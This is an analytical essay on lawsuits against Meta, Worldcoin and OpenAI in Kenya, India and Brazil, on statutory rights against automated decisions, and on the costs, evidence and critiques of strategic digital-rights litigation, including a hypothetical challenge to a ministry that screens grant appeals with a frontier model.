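Someone who sues Meta, the American owner of Facebook, or OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, usually has to argue about whether the local court may hear the case, because the servers, the engineers and most of the money are abroad. A borrower suing a Kenyan lender in Kenya doesn't have this problem. The argument took 28 months in the first of three Kenyan cases against Meta, and almost as long in the third.

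### Meta in the Kenyan courts

Daniel Motaung, a South African, reviewed violent and abusive Facebook posts in Nairobi for Sama, an outsourcing company that Meta had hired. In May 2022 he sued both companies, alleging human trafficking, irregular pay, union-busting and too little mental health care. Meta argued that its companies were American and Irish and did no business in Kenya. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri of the Employment and Labour Relations Court kept Meta in the case. *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, by Nothias, reports that he did so partly because Meta offered its products to Kenyans and earned advertising revenue from them.

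By then Meta had decided to close the Nairobi hub. In March 2023, 183 moderators sued for unfair dismissal and alleged that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. A judge held that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they had worked in Facebook's own software. Mediation failed that October, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt of its interim orders on the moderators' pay and psychiatric care. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases as "devoid of merit", Eastleigh Voice reported.

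Both cases could then go to trial, but press accounts record no final judgment in either. The moderators want 1.6 billion US dollars, or more than 8 million each, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that another 30 former moderators claimed 3.6 billion shillings in 2026, or 120 million each (under a million dollars). The gap between the amounts claimed per person suggests that neither is much of a guide to what a court would award. The Oversight Lab, which works on accountability in Africa's technology sector, was still calling for compensation in November 2026, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026).

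A court can make Meta pay for past work but can't make it keep buying work in Nairobi. In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies there after losing another Meta contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government has in effect sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. The concern about jobs is real, whatever one thinks of the government's choice.

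The third case concerns Facebook's algorithm. Meareg Amare was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia. In autumn 2021, during the war in the Tigray region, Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the party fighting the government. Three weeks after the first post, men followed him home and shot him dead. His son Abrham Meareg sued in December 2022 with the Katiba Institute and Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser whom Facebook users had also targeted. The plaintiffs say Facebook's algorithm recommends hateful posts and Meta treats African users worse than others. They want Meta to demote such posts, hire enough moderators who know the relevant languages, and pay into a fund for victims. Nothias puts the fund at 1.6 billion, while allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta* gives 2.4 billion dollars.

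Meta argued that the case was a contract dispute, since users accept terms that send disputes to American courts. It added that Kenya's constitution has no force abroad and that Meta's contractor had stopped moderating in Kenya in 2023. The claimants' supporters replied that the professor died because of what other people posted, so any terms he may have accepted were irrelevant. On 3 April 2025, the High Court of Kenya refused to strike out *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). Kenyan courts strike out only hopeless claims, and the parties disputed facts that required a trial. The judge also reasoned that moderators working in Kenya might have affected people's rights in other countries.

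The claimants' win was limited because the ruling relied heavily on the Nairobi hub. A company that answers Kenyans' questions from servers in Virginia, with no moderators or contractors in Kenya, could argue that the ruling does not cover it. Claimants would then have to rely on Gakeri's broader reasoning about customers and revenue, which he applied to a dispute over a job done in Nairobi.

According to Amnesty International (2025), the judge sent the case to the Chief Justice, who appoints a bench of at least three judges for such questions, and Meta asked for permission to appeal. On 12 November 2026, nearly four years after Meareg sued, the court was due to hear Meta's objection to new evidence.

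### Worldcoin: scans bought with tokens

Kenyan claimants got much further and faster against Worldcoin. The project, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, gives people a digital identity and cryptocurrency in return for a scan of their irises with a device called the Orb. In Kenya the tokens were worth about 7,000 shillings, or 50 dollars. The companies behind it were in the United States, Germany, the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands, and a Kenyan firm, Platinum De Plus, ran scanning for them. In June 2022 Kenya's data protection regulator told the companies to restrict their data processing, but that September their lawyers emailed to say they would continue.

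The Katiba Institute and four other organisations sued in August 2023. Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya ruled for them in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). Platinum De Plus had argued that judicial review applies only to public bodies. Aburili held that Kenya's bill of rights also binds private companies, and that a court may quash their decisions when they violate it. At the end of the case, the foreign companies objected that they had not been served abroad. Aburili found that their agents and lawyers in Nairobi had accepted the papers and argued the case for them without objecting. A company that has no agent in Kenya, or that objects at the start, could still raise that objection.

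The companies said they had filed a data protection impact assessment and updated it. The regulator thought it fell short of the legal requirements, and Aburili agreed. Her orders treat an inadequate assessment like a missing one, a point the 2021 Huduma Card ruling had left open. But she accepted the regulator's view in a few lines, so companies still have little guidance on what an adequate assessment contains.

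The judge wrote that the project was "luring desperate and poor Kenyans with cryptocurrency tokens". Read broadly, this reasoning would make it hard to pay poor people for data at all, and someone who wants 50 dollars and understands the bargain may resent a judge who forbids it. Her other findings are firmer. The explanations were vague, one consent covered several purposes, and operators installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf, which is not informed consent. She also found that the companies had not registered properly, had sent scans abroad without meeting the legal conditions, and had used the Orb without the required equipment approval.

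Aburili quashed the decision to collect the scans and barred further collection without a proper DPIA or in exchange for tokens. She gave the companies seven days to destroy the scans under the regulator's supervision. The regulator has since said the company erased all of them, according to RegTech Africa, and the Katiba Institute welcomed the deletion. The people whose eyes Worldcoin scanned received no money, and the claimants had not asked for any. Worldcoin may return if it registers, assesses the risks and stops paying in tokens.

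Deletion worked because a scan is a separate record. If a developer has already trained a model on people's data, an order with the same wording would remove the records but leave the trained model in use.

### ANI v. OpenAI: where does training happen?

The first big Indian case against an AI developer concerned training data. ANI, a news agency, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024 for copying its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. ANI is a business protecting its income, so this is strategic litigation only in a loose sense. But the result will bind many others, and six outside groups took part in the argument. Justice Amit Bansal reserved judgment in March 2026 after 32 hearings, according to CMS (2026), and refused an interim order that July.

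OpenAI had argued that it trains on servers in the United States, where Indian copyright law does not apply. Bansal provisionally rejected this argument. According to Conventus Law, a legal publisher, he treated storage abroad as the "terminal step" in a chain that began when OpenAI accessed articles in India. Otherwise any company could escape Indian law by moving its servers. He also relied on ANI's base in New Delhi and on the subscriptions that Indians pay to OpenAI.

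ANI lost on almost everything else. Indian law allows "fair dealing" with a work for a short list of purposes, one of which is "private or personal use, including research". Bansal held that training counts as research, and that it is private because only the model processes the stored text. Parliament had written "non-commercial" into other exceptions but not this one, so companies could rely on it. Bansal then found the use fair because ChatGPT does not replace a news agency and India benefits from AI. He also reasoned that an order to stop would hurt millions of users, and that money could compensate ANI, which had offered OpenAI a licence for 7.5 million dollars.

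The weak point is the word "private", which fits a scholar's notes better than the raw material of a product sold worldwide. ANI makes this argument in its appeal and adds a good one about fairness. OpenAI pays other publishers, including the Financial Times, for news to train on, so a market for such licences exists, and a court weighing fairness ought to consider the loss of that market. *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT* (Srivastava, 2026) reports a further argument from the appeal, that OpenAI calls ANI's articles a minuscule fraction of its data, so losing them could hardly cripple Indian AI. That is a fair point about ANI's articles alone, but Bansal feared that every other copyright holder would demand the same.

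ANI's evidence of copying in ChatGPT's answers failed because the models could not have memorised the articles ANI cited. Those articles dated from August and September 2024, while one model was trained on text up to April 2022 and the other on text up to April 2024.

In September two appeal judges refused to restrain OpenAI without hearing it first, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI vs ANI* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026) reports that on 21 November OpenAI challenged the finding that Indian law applies. OpenAI argues that merely accessing an article does not infringe copyright, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Asks Delhi High Court to Rule Indian Copyright Law Can't Cover* (2026). The judges listed the appeal for 5 December 2026. Whether Indian law applies matters more to campaigners than the copyright question, because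 the same reasoning could cover personal records that leave India for a server abroad.

### Brazil: a regulator stops Meta for two months

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, acted before any court did. In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy to let it train generative AI on Brazilians' public posts on its platforms. On 2 July the ANPD suspended the change and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about 9,000 dollars) for each day Meta did not comply. It thought that Meta had explained too little, made it too hard to object and exposed children's data. Meta relied on its "legitimate interest" in the training, a legal ground that allows some uses of personal data without consent in Brazil.

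On 30 August the ANPD lifted the suspension after Meta agreed to notify people, simplify the form for objecting and leave out the accounts of users under 18. The regulator acted much faster than the Delhi court, but it did not make Meta ask people's permission first. A full year of fines would have cost about 3 million dollars, so Meta probably complied because it wanted to offer its AI products in Brazil, not to avoid the fines.

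### The right not to be judged by a machine alone

Three of the countries in these cases have a statutory right aimed at automated decisions.

| Law | When the right applies | What the person can claim | Main exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA), section 71 | A decision with legal or substantial effects rests solely on automated processing meant to profile the person | A ban on such decisions | A contract with safeguards, or a law or code that sets out suitable protection |
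| Kenya, Data Protection Act, section 35 | A solely automated decision has legal or significant effects | Written notice, then reconsideration or a new decision that a machine does not make alone | Contract, consent, or a law with suitable safeguards |
| Brazil, general data protection law (LGPD), article 20 | A solely automated decision affects the person's interests | A review, and the criteria used | Trade secrets, and the reviewer may be another machine |

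Brazil's law originally provided for human review. The government removed that provision in 2018, and the president vetoed an attempt to restore it in 2019. If a company withholds its criteria as a trade secret, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

Brazilian courts have used the right most. In 2024 the Superior Court of Justice accepted that article 20 covers drivers blocked by ride apps, though an app may suspend a driver immediately over a serious complaint and hear them afterwards. In Kenya, section 35 is not among the provisions that Aburili interpreted in the Worldcoin case, and the Huduma Card ruling was based on section 31. In South Africa, Judge Twala decided the relief grant case without section 71. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, still attribute the checks' misreading of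 informal livelihoods to the lack of human review. The state could reply that a bank check looks up an amount and does not "profile" anybody, and the section's wording gives this argument some support.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 contains no such right. It lets the state process personal data without fresh consent to provide subsidies and benefits, on certain conditions, and the government may exempt whole agencies on grounds such as security and public order. State bodies are also exempt from the general duty to erase data. The Act does require anyone who uses personal data to make a decision about someone to ensure that the data are complete, accurate and consistent, which could help a family in the position of Telangana's ration claimants. But under rules issued in November 2025, most duties start in May 2027, so judges have had no occasion to enforce this requirement.

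### A ministry that screens appeals with a frontier model

None of the cases so far concerns a government that used frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to make decisions about people. Suppose a ministry receives 100,000 grant appeals a month and has ten officials to read them. It buys access to an American company's model, which reads each letter and bank statement, recommends allowing or rejecting the appeal, and drafts a reason. An official confirms the recommendation with a click. The country has the same data protection law as Kenya and a right to social assistance like South Africa's.

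The ministry has a reasonable case, because South Africa's grant tribunal cannot consider new evidence, and a model that can read a mother's explanation of a maintenance payment might do better. Claimants would have to show what is wrong with this system, not with machines in general.

A challenge on **legality** needs the least evidence. The claimant must show that no statute or regulation lets the ministry delegate appeals to software or send applicants' files to a foreign company. Only the ministry can be challenged on this ground, since the developer has no public power to misuse. A court could quash the decision to adopt the system, along with refusals made under it. The ministry could then pass a regulation authorizing the system and adopt it again.

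The DPIA argument depends on whether the processing is risky and whether the ministry assessed it properly beforehand. Katiba's 2021 win shows that a claimant needs to prove little else, and the Worldcoin ruling extends this to inadequate assessments. The ministry is the main defendant because it decides why and how to use the data. The developer normally processes the files on the ministry's behalf and is liable for its own breaches. If the developer also keeps the letters to train its next model, it is using them for its own purpose, and claimants could sue it as they sued Worldcoin's companies.

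A court can order the deletion of data, but it is better to stop the data from leaving the country. In December 2025, Justice Bahati Mwamuye suspended the sharing of Kenyans' health data under an agreement with the United States. Days later, another judge halted the whole agreement until the court could hear the case (JURIST, *High Court halts Kenya-US health deal over constitutional concerns*). Both orders could work without cooperation from anyone in the United States because the data were still in Kenya.

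Fair procedure would probably be the strongest argument for an applicant who has already lost an appeal. She must prove that the ministry did not tell her a machine was involved, gave her no usable reason or gave her no real chance to answer. The ministry will say that section 35 does not apply because an official confirms every result. But with 100,000 appeals, ten officials and 20 working days, each official has 500 appeals a day and less than a minute for each, too little time to read a bank statement. Officials may agree with the model 99% of the time simply because it is good, so a fairer test would add deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and count how many the officials catch. If they catch few, their confirmation is a formality. The ministry alone owes the hearing, and the court could set the refusals aside and order new decisions by people with time to make them. As in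 the Telangana ration case, nobody would have to prove how the software works.

A **social rights** claim requires proof that eligible people lose money they are entitled to. If 30,000 of the month's appeals come from eligible people and the model rejects 10% of them, it makes 3,000 exclusion errors a month. The claimant can't know this unless somebody rechecks a sample by hand, and the ministry holds the files, so she could first ask the court to order a recheck. The claim is against the ministry because the developer doesn't owe anyone a grant. A structural interdict would suit this claim. It would let the ministry keep using the model for approvals but require it to send every proposed rejection to a person and report error rates to the court each quarter. The claimant has an advantage that the South African and Kenyan litigants lacked, because stopping a tool that screens appeals does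 not stop payments to people who already receive them. It does lengthen the queue, which also hurts people, and a judge should ask by how much.

An **equality** claim needs a comparison between groups. A claimant could take 400 real appeals and submit each in English and in a careful translation into a minority language. If the model rejected 60 of the English versions and 90 of the translations, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Kenyan judges rejected the Nubian claim in 2020 partly because they found the evidence thin, and a paired test would answer that objection. The ministry is answerable for choosing the tool. The developer might be as well in Kenya, where the bill of rights binds private companies. The Ethiopian claimants are making a discrimination argument against Meta, but the court has not ruled on it. A judge could bar the model from handling appeals in the languages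 where it does worse until new tests show the gap has closed.

### Versions, variation and evidence abroad

South Africa's bank check follows a simple rule that refuses anyone with more than R624 in their account. The ministry in the example uses a set of instructions and a model with billions of numerical settings, and neither contains a rule like this. Publishing the code, as Colombia's Constitutional Court ordered for a pandemic app, would therefore reveal less here. The court's alternative, a meaningful explanation in plain language, fits better, but the reason the model drafts is not enough, because it can be fluent and still have little to do with what produced the recommendation. The ministry would need to disclose its instructions, the documents given to the model, and test results on cases with known answers.

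Outputs also vary, because the usual settings include some randomness. If the model rejected a certain borderline appeal 70% of the time, two neighbours with identical facts would get different results 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The ministry could run each appeal five times and take the majority, which would cut this to 27%. But it would also raise the chance of rejection to 84%, so if the appeal deserved to succeed, the model would be wrong more often. Rerunning one refused appeal once and getting an approval proves very little, so claimants should run many appeals many times.

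Testing a frontier model is in one respect easier than testing older systems such as Telangana's, which Amnesty International tried and failed to examine. Many frontier models are sold to the public, so a claimant who obtains the ministry's instructions to the model could run 500 old appeals through it 20 times each without the developer's cooperation.

The test would have to use the same version, however. Developers update models and withdraw old ones, so the model that refused a woman in March may no longer exist by the time of trial. ANI's evidence failed because its articles did not match the versions it was suing over. An early order to preserve records therefore matters more here than in the older cases. Those records would include which version handled each appeal, the exact instructions, the files supplied and the text that came back. An assessment done for one version may also provide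 little information about the next. Claimants could argue that a change of model needs a new DPIA, though no court in these cases has decided that.

The remaining difficulty is that much of the evidence about training and most of the developer's assets are in another country, whose courts may not enforce a foreign order and whose laws may conflict with it. Bansal noted that making OpenAI delete training data might breach its duties under American law to preserve it. The developer's contract with the ministry may require disputes to be resolved abroad, though an applicant who never signed it can argue that this clause does not bind her.

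For these reasons a claimant will usually do better to sue the ministry and seek orders that reach the developer through it. A court could forbid the ministry to use any supplier that won't keep records, allow outside tests or accept the court's authority. The supplier might withdraw, as Meta did from its Nairobi contractor, and the ministry would then need to hire more officials or find another model. It could run a downloadable model, perhaps a less capable one, on its own servers, which would keep the files in the country and let the ministry keep the exact version that made each recommendation.

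## What the lawsuits required

Running 500 old appeals through a ministry's model would take engineers, lawyers, money, and applicants willing to share their files. Claimants in the earlier cases needed most of these too. They have published a good deal about their evidence but very little about their budgets.

The table compares eight cases. "Unclear" means that public accounts name the organisations but not the advocates.

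| Case | Claimants | Lead lawyers | Main evidence | Filing to first judgment | Final outcome or present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar, India | K. S. Puttaswamy and others | Shyam Divan and other senior advocates | Official statistics, studies of failed checks | About six years | Court refused a review in January 2021, over eight years after filing |
| Identity law, Jamaica | Julian Robinson | Michael Hylton | Wording of the Act | Under 16 months | Act struck down in 2019, new law in 2021 |
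| Huduma Namba register, Kenya | Nubian Rights Forum and two human rights commissions | Unclear | Expert witnesses, residents' statements | About a year | Claimants appealed; a new government replaced the scheme |
| Ration cards, Telangana | S. Q. Masood | Colin Gonsalves, on appeal | Cancellations without a hearing | Under 15 months (dismissed) | Supreme Court order in April 2022; case still open in January 2024 |
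| Facial recognition, Buenos Aires | ODIA, CELS and two residents | Unclear | Records that a judge demanded | 21 months | Upheld after 28 months; system still off in December 2025 |
| National ID, Uganda | ISER, Unwanted Witness and a health group | Unclear | Field study, expert statement | Over three years (lost) | Unclear whether they appealed |
| SRD grant, South Africa | Institute for Economic Justice, #PayTheGrants | Jason Brickhill, with the Socio-Economic Rights Institute | Statements from 79 applicants, official reports | 18 months | Appeal judgment pending after 40 months |
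| Maisha Namba, Kenya | Katiba Institute; Haki na Sheria | Dudley Ochiel, for Katiba | Expert witnesses | No judgment after three years | Pending |

The Ugandan claimants brought the most field evidence of any group in the table, waited more than three years and lost. Robinson relied mainly on the wording of the Jamaican Act and won within 16 months. Eight cases can't establish a rule, and some courts are slower than others. But a claimant who challenges the text of a law avoids the slowest part of the work, proving what happens to people at clinics and ration shops. Delay adds to lawyers' hours and also gives a system time to grow. More than a billion people had enrolled in Aadhaar by the time of the main hearing.

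### Paralegals, advocates and experts

The first Huduma Namba case grew out of years of helping people with paperwork. Namati, which supports community paralegals (non-lawyers who help their neighbours use the law), worked with the Nubian Rights Forum in Kibera. Paralegals in its network have helped more than 10,000 people get identity documents, and Namati says this experience helped it see the risks in the new register. Two of the paralegals helped a young Nubian mother, whom Namati calls Ziya, after she had gone before a vetting committee more than ten times in over three years. Once she had her identity card, she told her story to officials, journalists and the United Nations. During the case, paralegals explained each hearing to residents, who filled the courtroom.

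A Nairobi law firm could hardly have found these people by itself. Despite their help, the judges rejected the Nubians' discrimination claim, which the community cared about most, and made Huduma Namba wait for missing regulations. Namati incorrectly writes that the court halted the scheme because it could exclude minorities.

Advocates sometimes work for little or no pay. ALT Advisory suggests delegating work within the team so that lawyers can take a case for free or at a reduced fee. But some volunteers told researchers for the Open Society Justice Initiative that they had eventually dropped cases to serve paying clients. It is unclear how many of the advocates in the table worked for free.

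Technical experts are harder to find, and the same ones give evidence in several countries. Privacy International gave evidence in Kenya in 2019 and 2024 and supplied an expert statement in Uganda. Tsui and Perosa (2022), in *Digital IDs rooted in justice*, studied campaigns in Indonesia, Jamaica, Pakistan and Uganda. They found that grassroots groups often thought the technical specifications of identity systems lay outside their work, probably because governments kept them secret and few people could interpret them. The groups also tended to get involved only after the government had launched a system, when helping people register was more urgent than changing the design.

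Friends of the court can fill only part of this gap. When three digital rights groups asked to join the Ugandan case, the state objected that they were introducing new evidence. CIPESA, one of the three, reports that Justice Wamala admitted their points as "legal concepts that are new, unfamiliar, unusual or unique", not as evidence, so the claimants still had to prove the facts.

Some groups are trying to build knowledge among both litigants and judges. Litigants from Uganda, Mexico, Kenya and Serbia compared their cases at an event described in *Contesting the Foundations of Digital Public Infrastructure* (Cioffi, Adelmant et al., 2023). In November 2025 the Katiba Institute helped train Kenyan magistrates on digital identity and data protection, according to Temple Law School's *Capacity Building for Digital Public Infrastructure*. Kenyan judges had said in 2020 that assessing the design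 of Huduma Namba was beyond them, so the need for such training is clear. The government could fairly object to magistrates being trained by a group that regularly sues it, although the judiciary's own academy was a partner in the course.

### What a case costs and who pays

The claimants' public accounts do not give a total cost for any of the eight cases. Costs orders, which make one side pay the other's lawyers, might help, but reports of these judgments seldom mention them. One exception, not in the table, is the Black Sash case in South Africa, where the court ordered minister Bathabile Dlamini to pay a fifth of the costs herself.

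The best cost figures come from Europe. Between 2020 and 2024, the Digital Freedom Fund made 57 grants for continuing litigation, which averaged 43,756 euros and went as high as 164,877 euros. Its 41 grants for research before a lawsuit averaged 28,592 euros, according to the fund's *Highlighting Litigation Success in the Digital Rights Community* (2025). A group that received one average grant of each kind would have about 72,000 euros. The full cost may be much higher, because a long case can need several grants and the total excludes volunteers' time.

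The A11 Initiative received a research grant of 24,545 euros for its challenge to Serbia's Social Card, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Digital surveillance of social protection in Serbia*. The grant was to pay for fieldwork, focus groups, interviews with social workers and welfare recipients, and an attempt to reverse-engineer the system. A11 also planned to consult groups in the Netherlands and Denmark that had fought similar laws.

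Elsewhere, funders usually support an organisation or a region, so it is hard to tell what they spent on a lawsuit. The Ford Foundation gave 300,000 dollars to a Latin American rapid response fund that covered campaigning and litigation from 2020 to 2022, and another 350,000 for 2025 and 2026. It also gave Argentina's Association for Civil Rights 210,069 dollars over 30 months, or about 7,000 a month for all its work on the internet and digital policy. A second regional fund, Indela, began in 2019 with money from Luminate, the Open Society Foundations, Ford and others (Fratti, 2019, *Open Call for Digital Rights in Latin America*). IDRC, a Canadian public funder that supported Indela, wrote that the region needed more varied funding. The same few foundations fund many of these groups, so a change of priorities at one foundation can affect many groups at once.

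Litigation costs little compared with the systems it challenges. The Open Society Foundations spent around 35 million dollars on all their human rights litigation worldwide between 2006 and 2018, while Kenya's government spent more than twice as much on Huduma Namba alone.

### The cuts since 2025

In early 2025 the United States froze its foreign aid and then ended much of it. Almost half of the African civil society groups that had US government money lost at least half their budgets, according to a survey summarised in Africa Solutions Media Hub's *From Fragility to Fortitude report by EPIC-Africa and @AfricanNGOs* (2025). In another survey that May, a third of 266 affected organisations said they were at imminent risk of closing, Comins reported in South Africa's *Mail & Guardian*. Many of these groups provide services such as health care and never go to court.

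CIPESA's survey is closer to the subject, because it covered its partners in African digital rights work. Kalemera reports in *CIPESA-Run ADRF Awards USD 140,000 to Eleven Digital Democracy Non-Profits* that 92% had reduced their programmes and over 90% were unsure they could operate for more than two months. US money had made up 20% to 60% of their annual budgets. CIPESA used the survey to choose whom to help, so respondents had a reason to stress their difficulties. It then shared 140,000 dollars among eleven groups, an average of about 12,700 each. CIPESA's director said it had lost funding too, which matters to litigants because CIPESA was one of the friends of the court in Uganda.

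Other donors are unlikely to fill the gap soon. France, Germany and the United Kingdom also cut their aid in 2024. Megatrends Afrika's *Debating Trump 2.0 and Implications for Africa* cites an OECD projection that aid for government and civil society would fall by 21% to 36% between 2023 and 2025. Some law centres have continued to win cases. SECTION27's *2025 Year in Review* reports landmark victories on health care and schooling in South Africa despite cuts in the sector.

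None of these figures counts the lawsuits that people could not afford to file. The only estimate comes from Europe. *DFF Helps Fill a Critical Funding Gap* (Vink, 2026) reports that two thirds of the projects the Digital Freedom Fund turned down did not go ahead. Only 81 of 240 applicants answered, and applicants have a reason to tell a funder that its money is indispensable. But competition for the grants is severe. In November 2025 the fund approved 13 of 73 applications (Vink, 2025, *Winter 2025/2026 update on new grants*). The fund supports cases in Europe, so groups in Nairobi or Hyderabad cannot apply.

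### Which evidence judges relied on

Judges have trusted the state's own records most. In the South African grant case, the grants agency itself had criticized its bank check, so the Treasury could not dismiss that criticism as campaigners' opinion. But official statistics cover only what officials chose to count, which hurt the Aadhaar petitioners because they had no official count of lost rations to cite.

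Field surveys can find people whom official records miss, as the interviews in Uganda did. But surveys are also the easiest evidence for a government to attack, because campaigners often carry them out and choose whom to interview. In the Aadhaar case, the majority set such studies aside as disputed and untested. A more rigorous design does not help if the results come too late, as they did in the Jharkhand experiment.

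In Buenos Aires, the most damaging evidence, the nine million queries, came from a court order. This method requires a judge willing to investigate, and the city had the judge in this case removed. Freedom-of-information requests cost little and don't initially require a judge, but agencies can refuse them. Telangana withheld its source code, and Juan Carlos Upegui waited more than four years for a ruling on access to Colombia's.

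Individual case files are most effective when there are many of them. South Africa's government did not answer the statements of 79 applicants, whereas the Nubian claim was weakened when Kenyan judges doubted one man's account. Files can also determine who gets a remedy, as with the two petitioners in Garissa who had proved their clearance. Claimants who can afford it should therefore collect several dozen files and check them against official figures before they sue.

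### What the impact studies measured

The most ambitious study of the effects of strategic litigation, by the Justice Initiative, took more than three years. Thirteen field researchers worked in 11 countries, including India, Kenya, South Africa and Brazil, and each conducted 12 to 50 interviews with claimants, lawyers, officials, judges and others. A group of about 40 practitioners then challenged the early findings. The cases concerned school segregation of Roma children, access to education, indigenous land and torture, not software.

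The researchers found that some claimants gained material benefits and that lawsuits worked better alongside campaigning. They also found that a series of cases often achieved more than a single landmark judgment. This fits Kenya, where Katiba could use the 2020 ruling in its 2021 case, and the 2021 ruling against Maisha Namba.

The Justice Initiative litigates, and its parent foundation pays for litigation. To limit bias, the Initiative hired researchers whom the foundation had not previously employed or funded, and 22 outside advisers reviewed their work. But the researchers had more material from lawyers than from judges or journalists. They also had no comparison group of similar disputes in which nobody sued, so their interviews can show that people believe a lawsuit changed something, but not what would have happened without it.

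The Digital Freedom Fund tries to count the results of the cases it supports. An outcome meets its standard when a grant recipient can describe a change, explain how the case contributed and supply evidence. By December 2024 its staff had logged 221 outcomes, of which 179 met the standard. Of those, 44% concerned law and policy and 37% concerned the digital rights field itself, such as groups coordinating better. At most 12 of the 179 were changes in the conditions of the wider affected community, which would matter most to someone like a widow without rations. The fund says, reasonably, that such changes take longer and are harder to trace once a grant has ended.

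### The case against suing

Litigators themselves made many of the criticisms that the Justice Initiative collected. One is that lawsuits use up a movement's time and money. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argues that even celebrated judgments have contributed little or nothing to change on the ground. The sociologist Catherine Albiston warns that going to court can make a movement less radical whether it wins or loses. Namati responds to these concerns by litigating "sparingly" and using the hearings for organising, as it did in Kibera. That can work where paralegals are already helping people, but a group with two employees may have to choose between working on the case and helping the people who come to its office.

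A second objection is that lawyers pursue their own priorities. Derrick Bell, an American civil rights lawyer and scholar, showed decades ago that litigators' aims could diverge from their clients', and Martin (2025) says the same of strategic litigators and victims. The divergence is easy to see in identity cases, where a privacy lawyer may want to close a database that a Nubian teenager is trying to get into. Funding can widen this gap. Tsui and Perosa found that international organisations could steer campaigns towards targets that local groups would not have chosen, and ALT Advisory warns that funders' conditions can push lawyers to sue too early. Martin takes part of the answer from the legal scholar Helen Duffy, who advises against separating strategic litigation sharply from ordinary legal aid. ASEEM did both in Hyderabad, through Masood's public interest case and the four families'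 own petitions.

Losing can also do lasting harm. In 1896 a carefully planned challenge to segregated railway carriages in the United States produced *Plessy v. Ferguson*, which entrenched segregation for decades. In the identity cases, the Indian majority's view that people cannot expect much privacy in their fingerprints appeared in a Kenyan judgment within sixteen months. Careful litigators sometimes decide not to sue. South Africa's Centre for Child Law feared setting a bad precedent for the whole continent, so it dropped a planned case against corporal punishment at home after four judges left the Constitutional Court at once. But where anyone may sue in the public interest, someone else can still bring a weak case.

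The hardest criticism to answer is that lawsuits do not address deeper causes. The Black Sash orders protected the payment of 17 million South African grants, but they did nothing for unemployed adults who had no grant. A Ugandan judge could order clinics to accept a voter card, but could not give Okye the birth certificate that nobody issued in the 1930s. The Justice Initiative answers that litigation is one tool among several and should support the others. Its own staff accept that suing can look undemocratic. OpenGlobalRights' *The value of strategic litigation amidst rising illiberal democracies* describes litigation as asking unelected judges to restrain elected politicians. Defenders can reply that people whom a system wrongly excludes are often too few and too poor to swing an election. Telangana weakens that reply, because the change of government there probably put more families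 on the ration lists than the lawsuit did.

Many litigants would have preferred not to sue. Unwanted Witness' *Making More Out of Government's Digital Identity Initiatives* explains that the Ugandan claimants tried other forms of advocacy first and met many barriers. They also had a recent reason to think a lawsuit might work, since the government had dropped its identity card requirement for Covid-19 vaccines soon after two of them sued in 2021.
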